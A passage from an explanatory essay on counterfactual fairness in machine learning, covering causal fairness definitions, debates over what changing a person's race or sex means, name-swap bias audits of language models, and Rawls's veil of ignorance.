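A university with a cut-off of 65 admits her but would have rejected her in the other group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count such a rule as unfair. Let Ŷₐ(U) be the prediction for someone with background factors U when their attribute is set to a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for all features x, groups a and a′, and predictions y,

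P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the equation describe the same person, who has features x and belongs to group a. The left side is the chance of prediction y as things are, and the right side is the chance had the person belonged to a′. The definition uses probabilities because the evidence may not determine the background factors exactly.

A rule that admits everyone whose inferred ability is at least 60 meets this test, because changing an applicant's group doesn't change their ability. In raw scores, the rule means a cut-off of 70 for the advantaged group and 60 for everyone else, so the university has to know applicants' groups to be fair to them.

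Kusner and colleagues make the same point about car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges members of that race. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on colour alone is counterfactually unfair, while a regression on colour and race is fair because it corrects for the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to aggression.

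This differs from matching people on everything except the protected attribute. Matching would compare the advantaged applicant with someone from the other group who also scored 70. The cut-off of 65 admits both, even though the advantaged applicant's ability is 60 and the other applicant's is 70.

### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues applied the definition to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year law school grades from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected both college grades and LSAT scores, so using any recorded feature directly could violate the definition.

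They built two fair models. The first assumed that a hidden factor, "knowledge", affects college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades, and used only the inferred knowledge. The second subtracted from each student's grades and LSAT score the part that race and sex predicted, and used what remained. They trained all the models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest:

| Model | What it uses | Typical error (root mean square) |
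|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, subtraction | What remains of grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair, knowledge | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are about 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. Some of this increase may not be a real loss of accuracy, because the researchers thought race and sex also biased the first-year grades they used to measure the errors.

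The experiment tested the two ordinary models for fairness by using the knowledge model to simulate each student with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, but changing sex made little difference because sex had only a weak effect on grades and LSAT scores. These results depend on the knowledge model being the correct causal model, which the experiment didn't test.

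### Why should an unchosen attribute make no difference?

The moral case for counterfactual fairness is that nobody should fare worse because of an attribute they did not choose. Kusner and colleagues imagine a borrower who defaults because a prejudiced employer refused to hire him. A lender that predicts the default is accurate, but it disadvantages him again because of a prejudice he could do nothing about. Counterfactual fairness requires the lender to rely on something the prejudice did not affect, such as the borrower's qualifications.

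Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, interpret the background factors as features within a person's control. This is doubtful, since applicants don't choose their ability any more than they choose their race. If an influence were unfair simply because it was unchosen, the university could not fairly use ability either. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat race and sex differently from talent, for example that society has made race and sex a source of disadvantage.

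The definition also detects unfairness to individuals that an average can hide. If changing everyone's race would help half of them and harm the other half equally, the average effect of race would be zero, but Kusner and colleagues would still call the predictor unfair. However, Silva (2024), one of the definition's inventors, accepts in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a predictor that decides by coin toss passes the test. Silva regards the definition as a limit on what information a predictor may use, and the designer must still find the most accurate predictor within that limit.

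American courts have used similar language. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) quotes a 1996 appeals court, which said that the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the ...". This test holds the employee's qualifications fixed, whereas Kusner and colleagues let them change along with race, so a 65-point cut-off passes the court's test but fails theirs.

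Another objection is that the borrower's risk of default is real, whatever caused it, and lending to him may leave him in debt. Silva takes this seriously and suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction. He also asks why the borrower should bear most of the cost of failure. Governments could insure such loans, and universities could help struggling students transfer to courses that suit them better. This is a good answer where such support exists, but a lender can't assume it does.

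### Which effects are fair?

Not every effect of a protected attribute seems wrongful. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley faced claims that its graduate admissions discriminated against women. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) reports that, in data on 4,526 applicants, Berkeley admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. The rates differed because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

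A smaller example shows how this works. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, whatever their sex:

| | Apply to the 60% department | Apply to the 20% department | Admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 800 | 200 | 52% |
| 1,000 women | 300 | 700 | 32% |

If sex affects which department people choose, some rejected women would have been admitted had they been men, which makes the admissions unfair under the original definition of counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in the Berkeley case, counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity if there is no hidden confounding.

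Path-specific fairness avoids this verdict by separating the routes through which an attribute affects a decision. Here one path runs directly from sex to admission, and another through the choice of department. If only the direct path is unfair, the test for a rejected woman is whether the university would have admitted a man with her qualifications who applied to her department. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) define path-specific fairness so that counterfactual fairness is the special case that includes every path. They also warn that enforcing such definitions can reduce welfare.

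*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) describes two ways to judge whether a path is fair. A sceptic considers every path unfair unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one whose dependence on the attribute people accept, such as department choice. A more benevolent observer considers every path fair unless it passes through a proxy, such as the applicant's name. The two views can differ about a path that nobody has examined, which the sceptic forbids and the benevolent observer allows.

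Nabi and Shpitser remove unfair effects by finding the model that stays closest to the data while keeping those effects at zero or within a chosen tolerance. To make a prediction, they average over the variables that lie on unfair paths, which discards the information those variables contain about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct those variables. If the university's test gives men ten extra points, they would subtract those points and keep the rest of each man's score.

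Chiappa and Gillam compared their method with Nabi and Shpitser's on census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. They counted the direct effect of sex and its effects through marital status as unfair. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 72% accurate, compared with 82% without the fairness constraint. Chiappa and Gillam's reached about 80% midway through training but fell to 74% when training continued.

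That experiment left in place the effects of sex on education and occupation that did not pass through marital status. Someone who thinks employers steer women into badly paid jobs would call some of those effects unfair too, and we cannot settle the disagreement from the data. Nabi and Shpitser say the choice of paths depends on the domain. A fitness test that fewer women pass may be a fair basis for hiring builders but not accountants. In his thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus calls such choices "deliberate judgment calls".

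Whoever makes a decision and answers for it, such as a university supervised by courts and legislators, therefore has to judge each path and give reasons. A statistician can only estimate how much of the gap each path accounts for. In the Berkeley case, Kusner and colleagues accept the path through department choice if the choice was under the applicants' control. A critic could reply that schools had steered women away from some subjects, or that the university itself decided how many places each department had.

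### Dividing a gap between its causes

Some of a gap between groups may not be an effect of the protected attribute at all. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate this with an employer in a state that prohibits discrimination against people with criminal convictions. In their example, 99% of men and 1% of women have convictions, and the employer hires the following shares:

| | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
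|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |
| Everyone | 5.95% | 5.15% |

Within each sex, the employer strongly favours people without convictions. It still hires a slightly higher share of people with convictions overall, because it also favours men and nearly everyone with a conviction is a man. If men made up half of each group, it would hire 3.5% of people with convictions and 12.5% of people without. The rest of the observed difference is spurious, meaning that it comes from a common cause, in this case sex.

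Plečko and Bareinboim divide the statistical parity gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Someone must then decide which parts a "business necessity" justifies, and the others must be zero. If nothing is justified, all three parts must be zero, and so must the gap. If applicants' choice of department is justified, the university may keep the indirect part.

The sizes of the direct and indirect parts can depend on which group one starts from. Suppose the less selective department in the admissions example discriminates, admitting 60% of men but only 40% of women. The overall rates are then 52% for men and 26% for women. If the department treated women as it treats men, the women's rate would rise to 32%, so the direct part is 6 points and the indirect part 20. If it instead treated men as it treats women, the men's rate would fall to 36%, so the direct part is 16 points and the indirect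 part 10. The first calculation fits a complaint by the women who applied, because it keeps their choices of department fixed.

The effects of group membership can also cancel out. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim's survey *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), which Silva discusses, one gender produces less on average, and the employer pays its members a bonus that exactly offsets the difference. Gender has no overall effect on pay, so pay appears counterfactually fair, even though the employer pays people differently for the same output. Silva replies that he and his co-authors meant the definition for designing predictions, not for diagnosing existing salaries, and that a path-specific version can treat output as a legitimate influence on pay. This reply defends the definition, but it also means that an auditor should not be reassured by an overall effect of zero.

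### When the data fit more than one model

All these calculations rely on a causal model that may be impossible to confirm from the data. Suppose half of the disadvantaged applicants score 50 and half score 60, while half of the advantaged applicants score 60 and half score 70. One explanation is that everyone in the advantaged group gains 10 points. Another is that tutoring adds 20 points to the weaker half of that group and nothing to the stronger half.

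| Advantaged applicant's score | Score in the other group, if everyone gains 10 | Score in the other group, if only the weaker half gain 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 70 | 60 | 50 |

Both explanations fit the scores perfectly. Researchers could not determine which is correct even by assigning people to groups at random, because they would observe only one score for each person. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable" and recommend treating causal models as provisional.

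The choice of model can change whether a policy counts as fair. If the university admits the top half of each group, its policy is perfectly fair under the first explanation but treats every applicant unfairly under the second. For example, an advantaged applicant who scores 70 gets in, but would have scored 50 in the other group and been turned away.

In a related result, Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on the joint distribution of people's attributes, features, outcomes and predictions can generally determine whether an attribute influences a prediction along an unresolved path.

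Some of the inventors of counterfactual fairness have proposed satisfying it approximately under several competing models at once. This is sensible if the models are similar, but here only a rule that gives everyone the same chance satisfies it exactly under both. For audits in which the causal graph is uncertain, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a simple summary, the share of people whose prediction would switch from negative to positive, or the reverse, if their attribute changed. An auditor could report how much these shares vary across plausible graphs.

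### Is it just statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the causal modelling behind counterfactual fairness achieves little more than statistical parity does. They first prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity, assuming that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. If predictions depend only on ability, and ability has the same distribution in both groups, then the predictions do too.

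Silva accepts this for simple models but points out that it does not hold in general. Counterfactual fairness allows a predictor to use anything the attribute does not cause, including features correlated with the attribute for other reasons. Suppose a person's birthplace influences their religion and is a useful predictor. Changing their religion would not change where they were born, so a rule based on birthplace can be counterfactually fair to religious groups and still select them at different rates.

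The main dispute is about the other direction, from parity to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that a trivial change turns any predictor that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. They define the background factor as the prediction itself. Parity makes predictions independent of group, so this factor is also independent of group, and the output of a rule that depends only on it cannot change when someone's group does.

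Silva objects that labelling a number as a cause doesn't make it one, and is right that the two criteria are not equivalent. The university that admits the top half of each group satisfies parity. Rosenblatt and Witter could label admission as the background factor and call the rule fair, but if the second explanation of the scores is true, every applicant would have got the opposite result in the other group. They do say that their theorem covers only cases in which the designer is free to choose the causal model. In those cases the theorem is correct but has little moral importance, because a rejected applicant's complaint is about what would actually have happened to her.

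Rosenblatt and Witter's practical findings are more troubling for counterfactual fairness. When they repeated the law-school experiment, the subtraction method's predictions still differed clearly between groups defined by race and sex. Silva attributes such failures to a wrong causal model, not to the definition, but a university that didn't know the true model would have to use a wrong one. A simple method that converts each student's rank within their group into the same rank in the whole population also had a smaller error than the knowledge model (0.921 compared with 0.936).

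That method never changes the order of two people in the same group, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider important for trust. The method seems right if a disadvantage affects everyone in a group equally, but if it affects some much more than others, keeping the order preserves part of the unfairness.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a more limited connection between counterfactual fairness and statistical parity. In its counterfactuals, chance events, such as a noisy neighbour disturbing someone's homework, are redrawn at random when the person's group changes. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to statistical parity among people with the same value of a hidden variable, such as ability. The groups' overall rates can still differ if their distributions of ability differ.

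### What made the data biased?

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the matching group measure depends on how the data came to link group and outcome:

| Source of the link | Example | Counterfactual fairness coincides with |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police bias affects which crimes lead to arrest | Statistical parity |
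| Selection on the outcome | Wealth and illness both affect who gets a lab test | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | Group and finances both affect who applies to a bank | Predictions that are right equally often in each group |

In the second case, suppose wealth and illness are unrelated in the population. They can still be correlated among people who get tested, because being rich and being ill each make a test more likely. Comparing only people with the same illness status removes that correlation, so equal error rates are the right check.

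Anthis and Veitch tested this on census data to which they added an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias. With measurement error, the counterfactually fair model gave positive predictions to almost exactly the same share of each group, but its error rates differed between groups by about 9 percentage points. It was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (77% compared with 83%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82% compared with 80%). A counterfactually fair model may therefore appear less accurate only because the records used to test it are wrong.

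These results are useful to someone who knows what kind of bias they face, but the results hold only if the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that changing a person's group would not change the true outcome. That may be the case when police record one group's crimes more often, but not when bad schools have actually reduced people's chances of success, which is the injustice behind many arguments for counterfactual fairness.

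Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) notes that this assumption can be too strict. Kilbertus and colleagues observe that designing a predictor naturally produces such cancellations, since engineers may adjust it until one effect offsets another. If a company adjusts its model until the groups' selection rates match, it cannot treat the match as evidence that the model would have treated each person the same had they belonged to another group.

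## What does it mean to change a person's race or sex?

A counterfactual test changes a person's group and keeps other things about them fixed, so someone has to decide which things. Suppose an employer fires a man because he is married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, so this looks like sex discrimination. But the employer would also have fired a woman married to a woman, which makes it look like discrimination by sexual orientation rather than sex. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, takes this example from Robin Dembroff, Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman, and agrees with them that facts about the employee are not enough to determine which comparison is right. The answer depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex, and on why sex deserves legal protection.

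Some critics think this problem affects nearly every counterfactual about race or sex. If being Black or being a woman is partly a matter of one's position in society, no single trait can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same.

### Signs and status

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, discusses a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. She accepts that disguises and similar experiments get around the practical problem that nobody can change a person's race. But she objects that treating race as something an experimenter can switch on and off reduces it to its signs, such as skin colour or a name.

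Kohler-Hausmann is a constructivist about race, which means she thinks history, not biology, created racial categories. Slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation gave social importance to physical features that would otherwise have very little.

Weinberger describes her example of a society divided into Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals, who must step off the pavement when a Royal approaches. An anthropologist who studied only how capes affect pedestrians would miss that people step aside because the person is a Royal, and that the cape is only how they recognize one.

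Kohler-Hausmann also argues that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, which both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. If so, establishing discrimination requires more than finding that race made a difference to a decision. It also requires an account of what the racial category is and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given what it is.

### Can sex be separated from its effects?

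*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs the objection at a technical assumption called modularity. Each arrow in a causal model represents a separate mechanism, and modularity means that one can change any mechanism without affecting the others. In the Berkeley admissions case, one arrow runs from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. Researchers rely on modularity when they calculate the effect of the second arrow with the first held fixed.

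Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the analogy of being Catholic. A researcher might draw arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection. By modularity, the researcher could then replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a temple for every Catholic without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd because the practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it, much as having two hydrogen atoms is part of being a water molecule.

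They think sex works similarly. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. They write that "math is a male-y thing", and that this is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. A model that removes this pattern but leaves "sex" unchanged no longer describes the category people worry about.

They support this with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because earlobes do not affect how people fare elsewhere. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be more serious. The patterns that a causal model treats as separate effects of sex are therefore part of why sex discrimination is wrong.

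This is a convincing account of what makes discrimination wrong, but a less convincing objection to every counterfactual. If *all* women applied to mathematics as often as men, the meaning of being a woman might well change, and we would learn little about admissions today. But if one rejected applicant had been a man, mathematics would still be just as male-dominated. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, just as someone can be Catholic and never go to Mass. They reply that causal models are supposed to describe general relationships, not individual exceptions. But one applicant's complaint only requires that the general relationship can hold while that person's circumstances change, and it can.

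The earlobe case also shows that finding a difference in treatment and explaining why it is wrong are separate tasks. To learn whether the officer was rejecting people for their earlobes, one would compare similar applicants with and without attached earlobes.

### When is a correlate of race part of race?

Algorithms often use information that is correlated with race without using race itself. *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (Hu, 2024) develops the constructivist view for these cases, proposing a "thick constructivist" account. On this account, to belong to a race is to occupy a social position that people are assigned because of their physical traits and that certain statistical regularities indicate. A decision based on the correlations that make up this position is itself a decision based on race, so there is no need to separate the causal effects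 of race from everything else.

The lender who scored people only by neighbourhood shows why this view is appealing. If living in the poorer part of a segregated city is part of what it is to be Black there, the lender is acting on race even if it has never recorded anyone's race.

It is hard to say which correlations count. In the same example, good credit histories were also less common in group A than in group B. If this difference is part of the groups' social positions, then a lender who uses credit histories is acting on race too, although that policy approved almost three times as many people in A. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that acting on sex is not always wrongful, and the same presumably goes for race. But then we can't conclude that a lender did something wrong just because it acted on race, and we have to rely mostly on the moral theory to decide.

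### From a strong conclusion to a modest one

One could conclude from these arguments that counterfactual tests of discrimination are meaningless, and Kohler-Hausmann (2019) comes close to this when she calls the counterfactual model of discrimination wrong. A more modest conclusion is that each test relies on a disputed account of race or sex that needs defending. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann take this second position in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024). They argue that empirical tests of discrimination need a sociological theory of race and a moral theory of fair treatment, and they say they are not claiming that such tests are impossible or misguided.

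Some researchers study what a decision-maker would do if they perceived a person's race differently, which avoids having to change the person's race itself. For example, would a prosecutor charge a suspect if the file gave the impression that he was white and everything else in it stayed the same?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what perceiving someone's race includes. They cite studies in which names that people associate with Black Americans also led readers to form beliefs about class and criminal record. If these beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who cancels them out by giving both suspects the same record is removing part of the effect of race. The researcher may have a good reason to do this, such as the view that people with the same record deserve the same treatment, but the choice is then a moral judgment about discrimination, not a statistical correction.

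A prosecutor may still see two suspects differently when their files are identical. If both files say that police made the arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may find the white suspect's presence there more surprising than the Black suspect's.

The choice of what to hold fixed can change the result. Suppose police arrest people in group A twice as readily as people in group B for the same conduct. Prosecutors ignore group membership and charge 60% of suspects with two earlier arrests and 40% of those with one.

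| What the two suspects have in common | Charged in A | Charged in B |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier arrests | 60% | 60% |
| The same past conduct (two earlier arrests in A, one in B) | 60% | 40% |

The first comparison gives no evidence that the prosecutors discriminate, while the second shows a gap of 20 percentage points. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar point about a study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white suspects with similar files at similar rates. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. But the finding is evidence of fair treatment only if prosecutors ought to treat equal records equally, even when the police have made the same record mean different things for Black and white suspects.

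It seems right to conclude that the table doesn't make either comparison meaningless, since each answers a clear question, but that an auditor who reports only one has to explain why it is the right one.

### Changing the signal

Weinberger defends counterfactual tests by giving a different account of what they change. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious job applications under different names. Applications with names like Emily or Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal. The experiment changed a signal that employers normally use to tell an applicant's race, without changing anyone's race or the employers' general ideas about race.

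Weinberger describes such tests with three variables: a category, a signal that reliably tracks it, and an outcome. The experimenter gives the signal the value it would normally have if the person belonged to the other category, and observes whether the outcome changes. The choice of signal therefore matters. Bertrand and Mullainathan left out the names Maurice and Jerome because people in a survey did not reliably identify them as Black names, although birth records showed that they were.

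A social category can be real within a society and still be distinct from its signals. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Authentic works are worth more only because of how people value art, but a collector who pays for an original wants a real one, not just a convincing certificate. To test whether authenticity affects the price, one could list a genuine painting as a forgery. Similarly, one could give a Non-Royal a cape and a stick and see whether other people step aside. The test would show whether people defer to Royals, but not why Royals have privileges.

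Sometimes a researcher can block the signal instead of changing it. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police stops by day and by night, assuming that officers can't easily see a driver's race in the dark. If the racial disparity in stops is larger by day, officers are probably taking race into account.

Weinberger admits that the approach fails when there are too many signals to change. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, with the same words and gestures. Many spectators disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, partly because he smiled so much. This doesn't establish that Clinton's sex did not count against her, because people judge smiling differently in men and women. A fairer test might have the male actor smile less, but an experimenter who starts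 adjusting every gesture that people interpret differently in men and women will find it hard to know where to stop.

Names on a résumé avoid most of this trouble, although they may also suggest that an applicant is poor. Weinberger concedes that changing a signal cannot by itself separate race from class. He says that deciding which signals count as signals of race involves sociological and moral questions. His position is therefore closer to the modest conclusion than his criticism of Kohler-Hausmann suggests.

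He does have a good argument against giving up such tests altogether. The law generally lets an employer reject someone out of dislike, but not because of race. To enforce this distinction, a court has to be able to ask whether race made the difference.

### Wrongs that work through wealth or schooling

A test that changes only a signal of race, such as a name, can miss serious unfairness. The lender who scored people by neighbourhood refused most of group A, but an auditor who swapped the names on every application would see no change in the decisions, because the lender did not use names.

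The auditor could also swap addresses, and every applicant from the South would get a loan if the form gave an address in the North. But this shows discrimination by race only if the address counts as a signal of race, and Weinberger's account doesn't settle whether it does. He says that redlining, in which banks treat minority neighbourhoods differently, relies on indirect proxies and raises more complicated issues than those he discusses.

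Schooling is a harder case. Suppose discrimination kept a Black applicant out of good schools, and an employer rejects her because she lacks a degree. Changing her name would not change the employer's decision. Weinberger's simple model of hiring includes a path from race through qualifications to the job, but he sets it aside on the moral assumption that an employer who considers qualifications is not thereby discriminating. Someone who rejects that assumption needs a different test for discrimination.

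Path-specific methods can count the effects of race that run through other attributes, but they still start by switching race from one value to another at the top of a causal diagram (Phenomenal World, 2019). To follow the path through schooling, one has to imagine the applicant growing up white. Weinberger points out that this would change so much about her life that she might never have applied for the job.

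The signal reading therefore supports only part of counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues suggested that one can intervene on how others perceive a person's race. This works for a name on an application, but it doesn't explain their law-school model, in which race affects students' grades and LSAT scores before any admissions officer sees an application. The relevant perceptions there are those of many teachers and other people over many years, and no single experiment could change them all.

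### Questions to answer before using a counterfactual

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) distinguishes three views of race: that it is biological, that races don't exist, and the constructivist view that society made them. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that counterfactual fairness fits only the first view, which they regard as scientifically outdated. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change, and if society made them, it is unclear how one could change race for one person alone. Their argument against the constructivist case is too hasty, because the signal reading makes sense of some such changes without treating race as biological.

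Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same. This is not quite accurate, because Kusner and colleagues allow anything that race affects to change with it. But Kasirzadeh and Smart rightly ask how designers can know which features race affects.

They don't reject all social counterfactuals. They ask designers to answer ten groups of questions before using one, and illustrate them with the claim that a university would have admitted Nora if she had not been Latina. The main questions are these:

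| Choice | Question about Nora |
|---|---|
| Theory of race | What does being Latina consist in, and whom did the designers consult about it? |
| Method | Do they use a causal model or compare similar possible worlds, and would the other method give the same answer? |
| Comparison | What justifies keeping almost everything about Nora fixed except her race? |
| Simplification | What do they leave out when they represent race as a variable? |
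| Harm | Could their theory of race get in the way of fighting racial injustice? |

The questions are useful because designers must answer them by stating assumptions that a formula can leave implicit. If one team lets Nora's school change with her race and another keeps it fixed, a critic can see why their results differ. But the list includes no standard for which answers are acceptable, so a designer could answer every question and still choose a bad comparison.

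### Names and pronouns in language models

Researchers often test language models by changing a name or a pronoun in the text and comparing the responses. The signal reading suits these audits well because the model receives only text, without a face or voice, and the auditor can control every word.

OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines how a chatbot treats its own users. The researchers gave the chatbot the same first message while varying the name it had stored for the user, and compared the responses for quality, harmful stereotypes and more general biases. They repeated each message many times because a chatbot can answer the same message differently. A single difference, such as recommending nursing to Emily and engineering to Greg, could be chance. But if the chatbot recommends nursing in 30 of 100 responses to Emily and 10 of 100 to Greg, the name is probably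 making a difference.

An auditor who changes a user's name still has to decide what the name stands for. A name can suggest age, class, religion or nationality as well as race and sex, so a difference in the results for two names may not be caused by the trait the auditor means to test. The user's message may also contain other signals. If a user mentions her pregnancy, changing her stored name to Greg does not produce the message a typical man would have sent.

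Some differences in a model's answers are fair. Suppose a parent asks whether a child who just turned 18 could be drafted into the American military. The right answer depends on whether the parent says "my son" or "my daughter", because the draft applies only to men. A model that gave the same answer to both questions would pass a simple swapping test, but one of its answers would be false.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such cases, with about 16,000 questions across eight scenarios, and tests ten models. It distinguishes descriptive questions, which are about facts such as who can be drafted, from normative ones, which are about values. For example, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. A third kind of benchmark tests only which traits a model associates with which groups. Wang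 and colleagues found that recognizing relevant differences is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias may make models worse at it.

Descriptive and normative questions need different evidence. Anyone can check a descriptive answer against the law, but a normative answer depends on a view about what groups have suffered and how an insult adds to that suffering. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state this kind of social and moral theory openly.

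A general-purpose model also lacks the single decision that most fairness definitions require. Anthis and co-authors argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that these definitions fit such models poorly. A bail tool predicts one outcome for a known set of defendants, so an auditor can count its false positives in each group. A chatbot may write a poem, explain a medical test and summarize a job application within an hour, often with no information about which groups the user belongs to. A false positive rate can't be defined for writing poems, and equal treatment in one of these tasks is little evidence of equal treatment in the others.

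An employer who uses the chatbot to rank job applications is again making one kind of decision, and can measure how often the chatbot ranks qualified people from each group too low. The employer could also swap the names on the applications. If the rankings did not change, that would be good evidence that the chatbot was not responding to the names, but it could still be marking applicants down for the schools they attended.

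## Which rule would people choose without knowing who they would be?

A man awaiting trial and the people who live near him may want different rules about detention, partly because each knows which errors would hurt them. John Rawls proposed judging principles of justice as if we lacked such knowledge. Computer scientists have used his idea to compare models, although their measures often draw more on his critics' ideas than on his own.

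### Rawls's original position

Rawls's original position is an imagined meeting at which free and equal people agree on the basic principles for their society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about psychology and economics, but a "veil of ignorance" hides their own characteristics, values and social position. Each wants an adequate share of "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever a person's aims are. Rawls considers the resulting principles fair because nobody can favour their own group.

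John Rawls argues that people choosing without knowing their place in society would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This last requirement is called the difference principle. The liberties have priority, so a society may not restrict them to make poor people richer.

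In Rawls's theory, bail falls under the basic liberties, not the difference principle that computer scientists usually borrow. These liberties include freedom from arbitrary arrest, which detaining a defendant may threaten, and the integrity of the person, which releasing a dangerous defendant may threaten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls has no rule for ranking basic liberties when they conflict, so reasonable people will often disagree about such cases.

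### When is it rational to prepare for the worst?

Part of Rawls's argument relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin is usually a bad rule. Suppose one lottery pays either $0 or $100, and another pays either 1 cent or $1. Maximin selects the second lottery because 1 cent is more than nothing. Rawls accepts that this is absurd and thinks maximin makes sense only under three conditions:

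1. The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The maximin option guarantees an outcome the chooser can live with, so that gaining more matters relatively little.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

He later said that the second and third conditions matter most. He thinks both hold when people in the original position compare his principles with utilitarianism, under which some people might lose their liberties to make others happier. The choice is also permanent, so someone who risked her freedom of conscience and turned out to belong to a persecuted religious minority could not choose again.

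The economist John Harsanyi replied that a rational person who has no idea which position she will occupy should treat every position as equally likely. If there are n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, her expected utility is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

This is the average utility, so she should choose the society in which the average is highest.

Suppose everyone in one society has a utility of 2, while in another, 99 people have 10 and one is a slave with −1,000. The second society's average is −0.1, so Harsanyi's chooser rejects it, as Rawls's does. But if there are 99,999 free people for every slave, the average is about 9.99, and Harsanyi's chooser accepts the risk while Rawls's still rejects it. Harsanyi's rule can therefore give terrible outcomes great weight, but it allows enough smaller gains to outweigh them.

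Rawls denies that his argument assumes unusually timid people. Even someone who enjoys gambling may sensibly insure her house, and she has more reason for caution when choosing principles that every later choice depends on. He also argues, without relying on maximin, that people in the original position must be able to keep their agreement willingly. Someone who had lost her freedom for other people's comfort could hardly endorse the principle that led to this.

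The maximin argument is strong against a principle that guarantees nobody anything, but much weaker against one that maximizes average utility while guaranteeing basic liberties, equal opportunities and a minimum income. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin isn't a rational strategy in the second comparison, and Rawls needs other arguments for the difference principle. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson 2018) rejects Rawls's conclusion altogether. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* (Motchoulski and Smolenski 2019) replies that Gustafsson models a collective choice as if it were an individual one, which already favours utilitarianism.

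### A measure for someone who could be anyone

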